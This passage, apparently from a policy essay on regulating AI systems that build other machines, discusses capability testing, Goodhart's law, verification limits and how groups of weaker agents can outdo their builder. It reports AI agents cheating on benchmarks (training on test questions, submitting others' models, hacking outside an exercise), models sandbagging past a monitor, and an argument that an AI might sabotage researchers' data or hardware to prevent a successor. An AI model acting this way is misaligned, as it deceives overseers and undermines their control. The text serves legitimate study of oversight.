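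This learning had limits. A few practice runs helped all the models plan a robot's whole route through a short L-shaped hallway from a map. On a longer and harder course, neither of the two models Berman and colleagues name completed the route once, even after twenty practice runs. The models also relied mainly on their most recent steps.

An AI agent may lose what it learned when its session ends, unless it saves notes or programs, as the models in the humanoid test did. Saved files can be copied, so one mobile robot that works out how to handle an awkward package could pass the method to every robot of the same type. An inspector who retested only the robots that had practised would miss those that had received the method as a copy.

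### Testing with a standard effort

The most direct way to estimate a product's potential capability is to try to raise its score before release. The inspector might have two weeks, a fixed computing budget, the usual tools and a team of engineers. AISI published a structured protocol for such experiments in July 2025. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require evaluators to keep adding computing power until it no longer helps a model complete harder tasks.

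This approach assumes the inspectors are about as good at improving the product as its future owners will be. The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against that, since a careful evaluator's standard set-up left a gap of 37 points, which OpenAI closed using its knowledge of how its models were meant to run. An inspector could require the developer's help, but a developer who wants the product to pass has a reason not to try very hard, and a product might conceal its ability. McFadyen and colleagues had very large budgets and still describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can draw out of a model.

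The inspector could add a safety margin to cover whatever the effort missed. This works only if later gains have a known upper limit, but the measured gains range from almost nothing to more than 80 points. ARC Prize found that the change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0% at low reasoning effort. On a scale from 0 to 100, a margin of 81 points would limit a builder that scored 100 to products at 19 or below, and those products could build nothing. A margin large enough for the worst case would rule out most useful building, while one based on the average gain would be too small for the products that matter most. The margin would also need to grow over time if newer models keep gaining more from extra computing.

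### Freezing the product or limiting its hardware

A regulator could forbid any change after delivery. The ban would have to cover the harness, the tools, the saved notes and the computing budget as well as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because OpenAI tripled a score without changing the weights. Such a ban is most plausible for a sealed physical product, or for a model that runs only on one company's computers. If anybody can download the model, many people could improve it, which is why Davidson and colleagues expect such improvements to be difficult to govern.

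A product that depends on an outside service can change even if its owner alters nothing. The robot company Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, according to Epoch AI. An inspector could seal every part of such a robot, and it would still become more capable when OpenAI supplied a better model.

Limiting the hardware only works if strong software won't run on a weak machine. Robotics offers some evidence that it won't. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly had the top rating on a benchmark for controlling robots, ahead of specialised models, but that it is far too large to run on board a robot and pauses for seconds between movements. Berman and colleagues estimate that a model would have to issue about 83 commands a second to control a legged robot's joints directly. Current models manage fewer than one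 every two seconds.

A machine can get round that limit by using a small controller for balance and walking while a larger model decides where to go. The larger model can be in a data centre, so a hardware limit needs a ban on network connections as well. Small programs are also improving. The walking controller *nanoG1* runs in a web browser, and MIRI finds that models' scores for a given amount of computing rise over time. A processor that was too weak to run a dangerous program when the inspector approved it may be able to run one a few years later.

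Mechanical limits are more dependable. Brodbeck and colleagues' mother robot could lift no more than 550 g, and no software would have changed that. A robot with no arm can't assemble anything by itself, whatever model controls it. But such a limit lasts only until someone fits a stronger part, and the mobile robot in the running example makes its own grippers.

### Retesting

Regular retests don't require anyone to predict how much a product will improve, but they work only if it doesn't improve much between tests. AISI earlier estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. At that rate it would grow almost sixfold in a year. The trend compares successive models, so it doesn't apply to a product whose software stays the same, but it roughly applies to one whose owner always installs the latest model.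 GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 46.1 in the humanoid test, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 in results published on 25 November. A robot upgraded from the first to the second would have gained about 25 points in under three months, and an annual test could have missed the change until the following autumn.

A product can also build many machines between tests. If it makes one a day, a quarterly retest may find it too capable only after about ninety have left, each approved against the product's old score or not checked at all. It would be safer to retest a machine whenever its software, tools or computing budget changes, and again just before it builds anything that can itself build. That delay would be practical for a factory machine that makes one mobile robot a week, but not for a program that starts a new agent every few seconds. The inspector must also know where all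 the copies are, because a copy running on somebody else's computer would otherwise go untested.

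## Could a capable builder pass the test and still make a stronger machine?

The descending rule gives a builder, or the company that owns it, a stake in the test results. A builder may make anything that scores lower than it does, so it may make a wider range of machines when its products' scores fall or its own score rises, even if the machines haven't changed. Retesting every machine at the right moment doesn't remove that stake.

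The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in connection with British monetary policy. Statistical relationships that had held for years tended to collapse once the authorities used them to control the economy. The usual short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this can happen:

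- In the regressional type, a score is partly ability and partly luck, so anyone who picks the highest scorers also picks the luckiest.
- In the extremal type, score and ability go together in ordinary cases but not in the unusual ones that a determined search turns up.
- In the causal type, score and ability go together, but the score doesn't produce the ability, so changing one leaves the other as it was.
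- In the adversarial type, somebody with a different aim knows which measure the regulator uses and shapes the result to suit.

### Moving the two scores

The regressional type can mislead an inspector even when everybody is honest. Suppose a company tests many versions of the factory machine's control software. Their true abilities average 70, with a standard deviation of four, and the test adds a random error with a standard deviation of three. The company keeps a version that scored 80. If both follow bell curves, true ability accounts for 16/25 of the variation in scores, so the version's expected ability is

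70 + (16/25) × (80 − 70) = 76.4.

A product whose ability and score are both 78 now passes, although it has about a 75% chance of being better than its builder. Retesting the chosen version corrects most of this error, because its luck is unlikely to repeat.

Part counts are an example of the causal type. Robots with more parts can generally do more, but a builder that casts forty brackets as a single piece cuts the robot's part count by 39 without making it weaker. The builder can also raise its own score. An AI system that practises on old test questions may score higher without getting better at real work.

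The extremal type matters when a builder can try thousands of designs. An average over many skills is a fair guide to models that companies trained for general use, but a wide search will also find lopsided designs, like the product that scored 12 points below its builder overall and 25 points above it at training AI models.

The adversarial type requires someone who wants a particular result. A company that wants to make stronger machines can try to raise its builder's score, since every extra point raises the ceiling for everything that builder makes. Comparing products with a fixed reference machine removes this incentive and also stops drift through error margins, but the company still has an incentive to lower the product's score.

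### Agents that train models

*PostTrainBench* offers unusually direct evidence of what AI builders do when their products are scored. Each of its 28 tasks pairs one of four small base models with one of seven benchmarks, which range from school arithmetic to medical advice. The agent gets ten hours on a graphics processor and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It may use any method except training on the benchmark's questions, altering the testing software or submitting a different model. Afterwards another language model reads the agent's code, and any run it flags for cheating gets the base model's original score.

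The untrained models averaged 7.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, raised the average only to 9.9%. About half a year later, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 23.2%. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* reported that the agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had trained one of the four base models to a score of 36.5%. That base model scored 4.5% untrained and 44.8% in its developer's official version, so the agent had closed about four-fifths of the gap.

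A test score earned without cheating can still be a poor measure of general ability. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using other software correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had tuned its version for many uses, while the agent had ten hours to train for this one test. Ranking the two models by this test alone would put the agent's version first, even though it was less general.

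Low scores can be just as misleading. On a multiple-choice science test, where guessing should earn 25%, the smallest base model got 8.5%. *PostTrainBench* attributes much of this kind of failure to answers in the wrong format. Without any training, a few worked examples and a simpler prompt format raised the base models' overall average from 7.5% to 18.1%.

An audit raised 23 flags for cheating against five agents, most often because an agent had loaded the benchmark's questions and trained on them. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of a science benchmark ten times so that its model would memorise them. Others copied questions into their training scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. After its own training runs produced garbage, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's official model and acknowledged this in a note in its script.

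Not all of this was deliberate. One benchmark's questions are in a public file labelled as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used the file, apparently without realising that it contained benchmark questions. In another run, the same agent acknowledged a ban on using OpenAI's service to write training data, but used the service more than four hours later, after several failures. By then the ban had probably dropped out of the agent's context window.

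Claude Opus 4.6 was the best trainer and was also flagged for cheating most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. *PostTrainBench* takes this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding things to exploit. But one agent is weak evidence of a trend, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second with 21.6%, had no flags. The language model that judged the runs may also have missed some cheating or flagged innocent work.

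### How often do they cheat?

The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and cheating when it tested five leading models on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. All five cheated without being prompted to, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. They looked up solutions online, attacked systems outside the exercise and searched the testing software for answers. The institute thinks that training methods strongly influence this behaviour, and warns that cheating can make a test overstate a model's ability.

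Cheating rates vary much more across a wider range of companies. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

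If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at that rate on a capability test of 100 tasks, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once, but cheating would raise its score by less than a point on average. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, an inspector would have little idea what the score meant.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench at 11%, well above its 4.1% in Gray Swan's results. The next-lowest rate was 39%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. An inspector therefore can't use a builder's rate from one published test to correct scores on another.

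Asking the builder doesn't settle the matter, because the models in AISI's study described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. The builder's written reasoning may help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding that 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit justification, which often treated the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. But AISI's models rarely flagged their cheating in this way.

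All of this evidence concerns scores that were too high. An inflated builder score directly undermines the test by raising the ceiling for the product, while an inflated product score makes the product less likely to pass. No study found so far shows a builder understating a product's ability to satisfy a descending rule. The nearest case is a 2025 result by Gasteiger and colleagues, cited in *PostTrainBench*, that models can hold back in machine-learning experiments without a simple monitor noticing.

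The agents in *PostTrainBench* tried to get high scores because researchers had told them to. Under a descending rule, a low score would earn the reward, so it is reasonable to expect some of the same behaviour in reverse. This is an extrapolation, but researchers could test it fairly easily by running the same tasks with a ceiling on the product's score.

### Reading the program instead

An inspector who distrusts scores could examine the product's program and work out what it will do. Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, proved that no general procedure can detect every self-replicating program. Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, gives the proof in brief:

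1. Suppose somebody has a procedure S that examines any program and correctly reports whether it copies itself.
2. Write a program that contains S and applies it to the program's own code.
3. If S reports that the program copies itself, the program does nothing. If S reports that it doesn't, the program copies itself.

S is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist. As Sayama points out, the proof also works if copying is replaced with any other behaviour, which would include building something above the program's own level. Moser and colleagues used the same argument against automatic gates.

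Sayama then connects building more closely to the halting problem. A program could try to find out whether other programs stop by simulating them. Given its own description, it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. Similarly, von Neumann's machine, given a tape that describes it, builds a machine with the same tape, which builds another. A self-printing program is different because it stops after printing its text, whereas each finished machine starts building another.

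The simplest way to inspect a builder is to let it build and see whether its line of machines ends. If the line never ends, the inspection never finishes, and the inspector has started the replication that the rule was supposed to prevent.

### A rulebook for gatekeepers

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) presents a theorem about a job very like the regulator's. A gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook of what to allow and another of what to forbid, and every entry needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. In the simplest case, a program must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle compares to opening a safe.

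The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it opens the safe, but confirming that a program will never open the safe is harder. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from four upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still open when Pérez-Acle wrote, is that no such number exists. The program is short and easy to read, but certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture. A program can also run any other computation first and open the safe only if that computation finishes, so a gatekeeper who could certify every safe program could also solve the halting problem.

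"Never build a machine at or above your own level" is a prohibition of the same kind, even if we assume, generously, that an observer can recognise such a machine on sight. An inspector may catch the mobile robot building another mobile robot, but can't prove that it never will, because even after a thousand grippers in a row the next product might not be a gripper.

Adding more rules still leaves some safe programs uncertified. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook doesn't certify. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it and opens the safe if it finds any. Certifying the program would therefore make the rulebook wrong, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut.

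With a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program for the whole period. But to be right about every program, it must sometimes use nearly all of that time. A program can run the gatekeeper's procedure on itself and then do the opposite, so if the gatekeeper reaches its verdict with time to spare, the verdict on that program is wrong.

Programs like these hardly ever arise by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 64 steps missed two of the unsafe ones, and a test of 128 steps missed none. A long test might therefore be good enough for an inspector checking ordinary products. But a capable builder doesn't choose programs at random, and it may know how the inspector's test works. When Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers, only the gatekeeper that used the whole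 time limit classified them correctly.

Pérez-Acle advises writing requirements about what a program visibly does. An inspector can confirm from a finite record that a builder submits its first design before it assembles anything, and nothing the builder does later can undo that. But no finite record can establish whether all the builder's future products will be lower-level.

### Refusing what nobody can verify

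Despite the theorem, a regulator can still approve what inspectors can verify and refuse everything else. It only needs a checkable list that includes every program it has to admit and none that it has to keep out. Some computer systems already do this. Linux can load small extension programs into the core of the operating system, and its verifier rejects any that it can't prove safe. Another scheme, proof-carrying code, requires every program to come with a proof that the recipient can check.

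The drawback is that the regulator also turns away safe machines. Pérez-Acle measured this on very small model programs, for which exact answers are possible. The simplest list admitted only programs that don't contain the forbidden operation. It never let an unsafe program through, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe programs with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated list could admit more, but the theorem shows that no list can admit all the safe programs once programs may be of any length and run for any time.

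Suppose builders propose 1,000 products, 20 of them are unsafe, and inspectors can verify half of the safe ones. The regulator approves 490 and refuses 510, including 490 safe ones. Refusing those 490 may well be worth it if one of the 20 unsafe products could have started runaway replication, but probably isn't if the worst of the 20 would have jammed a conveyor belt.

The policy would also affect some machines much more than others. The gripper would pass, because an inspector can see that it has nothing to build with. A control program with a fixed list of movements might pass too. A large AI model would almost certainly fail, since nobody can yet prove what such a model will never do, so the policy would amount to a ban on AI systems that build AI systems. Builders might adapt by making products in a form that inspectors can verify, as programmers do for Linux, which would reduce refusals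 over time. No such form exists yet for AI models, and developing one would take a considerable advance in research.

### Would a builder want a stronger successor?

So far the builder has had either a wish to pass the test or instructions to do so. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system pursuing goals of its own would have good reason not to make a stronger machine at all. People worry that a system more capable than they are might have conflicting goals and get its way. The builder is in the same position with regard to its successor. (Salib means words like "want" and "fear" as descriptions of how the system would act, and nothing depends on whether it has feelings.)

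A successor given the same goal as its builder can still work against it. In Salib's example, a system that makes paper clips builds a better one and copies its goal across. If each system's goal is to make as many paper clips as possible itself, the two compete for metal. The builder could instead give both systems a single shared goal that counts the paper clips made by either. Training can still go wrong, because systems learn to value whatever happened to earn rewards. The builder may have come to value bending metal while its successor learns to value casting it, in which case the builder would regard every paper clip the successor casts as wasted metal.

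Whether a builder acts on this worry depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: seeing the risk, improving themselves, and aligning a successor (making sure it has the builder's goals). Three of the six possible orders lead to immediate and unlimited self-improvement, because the builder can align its successors before the risk would stop it. Salib expects the easiest ability to come first, and thinks seeing the risk is easiest and alignment is hardest. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

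The evidence since then points the other way. METR has estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI systems doing research, which are now helping to build stronger successors.

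This doesn't quite refute Salib, who was writing about systems that choose for themselves whether to improve. Salib explicitly excludes AI tools that people use to improve AI, and calls them a serious danger. But this exception covers most of the building a regulator would have to deal with today. The agents in *PostTrainBench* trained models because researchers asked them to, and a company that wants a stronger model can ask for one too. Being able to explain the risk doesn't necessarily stop anyone, either. Many people who accept that advanced AI is dangerous still build it, partly because they expect their competitors to.

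The argument also has gaps for a builder that does follow its own goals. Salib concedes that better hardware is a fairly low-risk way for a system to improve, since its goals would probably survive the change. But a faster copy could easily rank above its builder. Copies at the same speed threaten the builder only if its goal refers to the builder itself, as when a system wants to be the one that bends the metal. Salib thinks most goals would be like this. A builder that didn't mind which machine did the bending would have no reason to stop at one copy. And if AI research produces a reliable method of alignment, a builder could use it to make successors as strong as it liked.

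A builder that did fear stronger machines might be useful to an inspector, because both would want to know whether a product was really weaker. But it would also have reasons to interfere with people. Salib suggests that such systems might corrupt researchers' data or damage their hardware to stop them from creating a superior model, partly because companies stop running obsolete models. A regulator would also need to know that the builder had this fear, and Salib's argument assumes that nobody, including the system itself, can yet read a trained system's goals.

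## Can many weaker machines together outdo the machine that built them?

A builder can gain power without misleading anyone. Suppose the factory machine makes 101 products, and each really ranks below it. The descending rule allows all 101 because it compares the factory machine with one product at a time. Whether the products can together outdo the factory machine depends on how their abilities combine.

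### A majority of 101

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a jury that decides by majority is more reliable than its members. The same calculation applies to machines that answer yes-or-no questions. Suppose the builder is right 90% of the time and each product is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that the products' errors are independent, so one product's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

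With three products, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

Three products are therefore slightly better than one. For n products that are each right with probability p, where n is odd, the chance of a correct majority is

the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is again a binomial coefficient. For 101 products the sum runs from k = 51 to k = 101 and comes to about 0.98. As a rough check, the average number of right answers is 60.6, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer products are right. That is about two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time.

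The group overtakes its builder at 41 products, when the majority is right 90.3% of the time, compared with 89.8% at 39. But voting makes a group less accurate than its members if they are usually wrong. If each product were right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 would be right only about 2% of the time.

### Shared errors

Products of the same builder are unlikely to make independent errors, because they often share a design, training data or both. Suppose that on a fraction x of the questions all 101 products give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, and that they answer the rest independently. Each product is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now right with probability

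0.6x + 0.98(1 − x).

If x is one half, the majority is right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the builder. The group is less accurate than the builder once x passes about 0.21. Adding more products hardly helps, because even an unlimited number can't be right more than 1 − 0.4x of the time, which is below 90% when x is more than a quarter.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent agents a group is worth. If N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the effective number is

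N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.1, 101 agents are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than ten. (This measures how much independent information the group has. The accuracy of its votes also depends on how the errors are shared.)

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested up to 30 copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one condition, debate, the copies answered a question, read one another's answers and then revised their own twice. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies were worth about 1.2 independent agents, mostly because they agreed before reading one another's answers. On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, 30 copies that reviewed only their own work were worth about six, but 30 that debated were worth 1.8. Debate corrected individual mistakes, but copies that only reconsidered their own answers improved almost as much. Mixing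 models from different families was the only change that raised the limit on how many independent agents a group was worth.

This gives a builder a reason to vary its products. Together, 101 different machines can perform far better than 101 copies of one machine, even if every machine has the same individual score.

Even a very small difference between the machines can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and tended to make the same choice. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 of eight jobs with no added numbers, 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. With Gemini, different numbers raised the average from 5.04 to 7.25. They had no effect on a third model, Haiku, whose agents all made the same choice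 whatever number they saw.

### Learners slightly better than chance

Condorcet's result assumes that errors are independent. In machine learning, a trainer can arrange for learners to make different errors. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had asked whether a method that does only slightly better than guessing could be turned into one that is almost always right. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it could. The method trains three learners in turn:

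1. The first learns from ordinary examples.
2. The second learns from a selection of examples on which the first is right exactly half the time, so it can't succeed by copying the first.
3. The third learns only from examples on which the first two disagree.
4. The three then vote on each new case.

If each learner is wrong with probability e on the examples it was given, the vote is wrong with probability at most 3e² − 2e³. For e = 0.4 that is 0.352, exactly the error of three independent machines that are each right 60% of the time. The trainer can then replace each learner with a trio of its own, and repeat:

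| Learners | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% |
| 3 | 35.2% |
| 9 | 28.4% |
| 27 | 19.7% |
| 81 | 10.1% |
| 243 | 2.8% |

A builder with a 10% error rate is just ahead of 81 such learners and well behind 243.

The guarantee requires each learner to beat chance by some fixed margin on whatever selection of examples it receives, even one made up entirely of hard cases. A product that is right 60% of the time because it does well on easy questions and guesses the rest doesn't qualify. Somebody also has to provide a large supply of examples with correct answers. A builder that is wrong 10% of the time can't reliably provide them from its own judgement, but it may not need to, because the correct answers for many tasks can be found by observing what happens, such as whether a weld holds. Something also has to choose the examples and count the votes, but it doesn't need to be good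 at the task itself.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models of the time, working alone, usually succeeded with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

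They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and made a separate call to it for each vote on each move. A call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept collecting votes until one answer was three ahead of every other. If a single vote is right with probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the answer that first gets k votes ahead is right with probability

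1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose one vote in a thousand is wrong. Without voting, the chance of getting through all the moves without a mistake is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The real system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need slightly more votes per move.

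Errors needed to be independent here too. The system threw away any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because such answers often came from a model whose reasoning had already gone wrong, and these answers tended to be wrong on the same moves. In an early check on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. One move in the full puzzle still took 18 rounds to settle.

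The group's million-move task was easier than it sounds. The prompt included a working strategy that the model only had to carry out, and a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. The group was also compared with stronger models that made only a single attempt. A stronger builder could use the same voting scheme, and a single machine with enough time could cast every vote itself. For software, then, some of a group's advantage comes from using more computing time.

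### A strong lead with weaker helpers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent, Claude Opus 4, planned the research and created sub-agents running the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. The sub-agents searched in parallel and reported back. On an internal test of research questions, this team outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. If that is a relative gain and Opus 4 had scored 40 out of 100, the team would have scored 76. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and didn't find it.

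The team also used far more computing. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's gain may therefore have come from using more tokens, although a single agent can't always use extra tokens well because its context window fills up.

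The team that beat Opus 4 working alone also included Opus 4. The result shows that a builder can do more with its products than without them. It doesn't show that a group of Sonnet 4 agents would have beaten Opus 4 by themselves. A regulator should still care, because the descending rule doesn't stop a builder from working with what it has built.

### The same budget for teams and individuals

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed the difference in spending. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across nine models and six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all, and gave a team the same total computing budget as an agent working alone. Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3% worse. The average conceals an enormous spread:

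| Task | Change in performance with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. The crafting task is harder to divide because each move depends on the one before. A team might have one agent look up a recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, while only a third did necessary work. Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

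Two results suggest that teamwork does not make up for weaker machines. On the web research task, centrally led teams that mixed strong and weak models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only strong models. In those teams, strong sub-agents also mattered more than a strong lead, whereas Anthropic's arrangement puts the stronger model in the lead.

An equal budget is the right comparison for an engineer deciding how to spend money. It is less suitable for a regulator, because a builder that makes a thousand robots usually gives each one its own processor and battery, so the group's resources grow with its size.

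### From eight agents to ten thousand

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew. *AgentFugue* (2026) reports a less severe limit in tests that connected up to eight copies of one model through a shared hub and gave them difficult web searches. Individual accuracy stopped improving at about five copies, but the team's combined answer kept getting better, whichever method combined the answers. Each copy also ran fewer searches because it could use what the others had found.

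The largest team by far solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved that it can, some 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. If all 10,000 worked throughout, their combined working time was about a century.

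Coordination on this scale is therefore possible, but the agents were not weak. They ran an internal model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI gives no result for one agent working alone with the same total budget. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians also directed the work, moving agents onto the most promising problem and passing useful ideas between groups. No experiment so far has had a builder make thousands of weaker agents and then compete against them.

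### Teams that check less

Several studies found that teams behave worse than one agent running the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked for a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. In the teams, a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

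With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An inspector could not have predicted either of Mythos Preview's gaps by testing the model alone.

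Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice patients it would harm, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Reviewing one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

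The two goals here conflict, so a program that misses more patients also saves more money, and a low safety score doesn't mean the team is weak. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found the same combination across 12 tasks: teams were better than single agents at meeting business goals and worse at behaving as their developers intended. Both results make groups more worrying for a regulator, since a group may be more effective and less careful than the machine an inspector tested.

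*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides better evidence that groups can be less capable than a single agent. In one simulation, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. When one Claude Opus 5 agent acted for everybody, it completed 64% of the most valuable work possible. When each researcher had a separate Opus 5 agent, and the agents could message one another, they completed 30%. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16.

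These agents served different people with competing requests, whereas a builder could give all its products one goal. The failures were also fairly easy to fix. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to get the most value from the budget, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent. In a simulated clinic, extra instructions such as "book before ending the call" raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for one agent handling every patient. A regulator who assumes that weak machines are poor at teamwork could therefore be wrong once someone gives them better instructions.

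### Five ways to get ahead

A group of products can outdo its builder in at least five ways, and the number of products needed varies widely among them. The figures below are invented, except for the accuracy figures, which come from the voting example.

| Advantage | One product | Builder | Products needed to beat the builder | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Finishes a job in 10 hours | 5 hours | 3 | Steps that must happen in order |
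| Coverage | Finds a hidden flaw 5% of the time | 50% | 14 | Products that all look in the same places |
| Accuracy | Is right 60% of the time | 90% | 41 | Shared errors |
| Physical force | Lifts 30 kg | 200 kg | 7 | Too little room to grip the load |
| Persistence | Is out of order on 10% of days | 1% | 3 | A fault or power cut that stops them all |

The speed figure assumes that two of the ten hours can't be divided. Three products then need 2 + 8/3 hours, or four hours and 40 minutes, and adding more can't bring the time below two hours. Anthropic's parallel searches cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions because little of the work had to happen in order.

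For coverage, the chance that all 14 products miss the flaw is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, so the group finds it 51% of the time. Voting improves accuracy only if most members are right, whereas a search succeeds if one member is right and something can recognise the answer. A product that fails 95% of the time is useless as a voter on yes-or-no questions, but a large enough group of them can be dangerous at breaking into systems, because a successful break-in is easy to recognise. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which teams of language-model agents broke into software through previously unknown flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

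Physical force adds up more simply, although usually with some loss. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, whose name Bertalanič and Fortuna borrow, found over a century ago that people pulling on a rope together pull less than the total of what each can pull alone. Mobile robots might lose force in the same way, so a load that seven should be able to pull, judging by their individual strength, might take eight.

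Persistence matters most if people want to stop the group. They can switch off a factory machine at one socket, but they have to find every one of a thousand mobile robots to stop them all.

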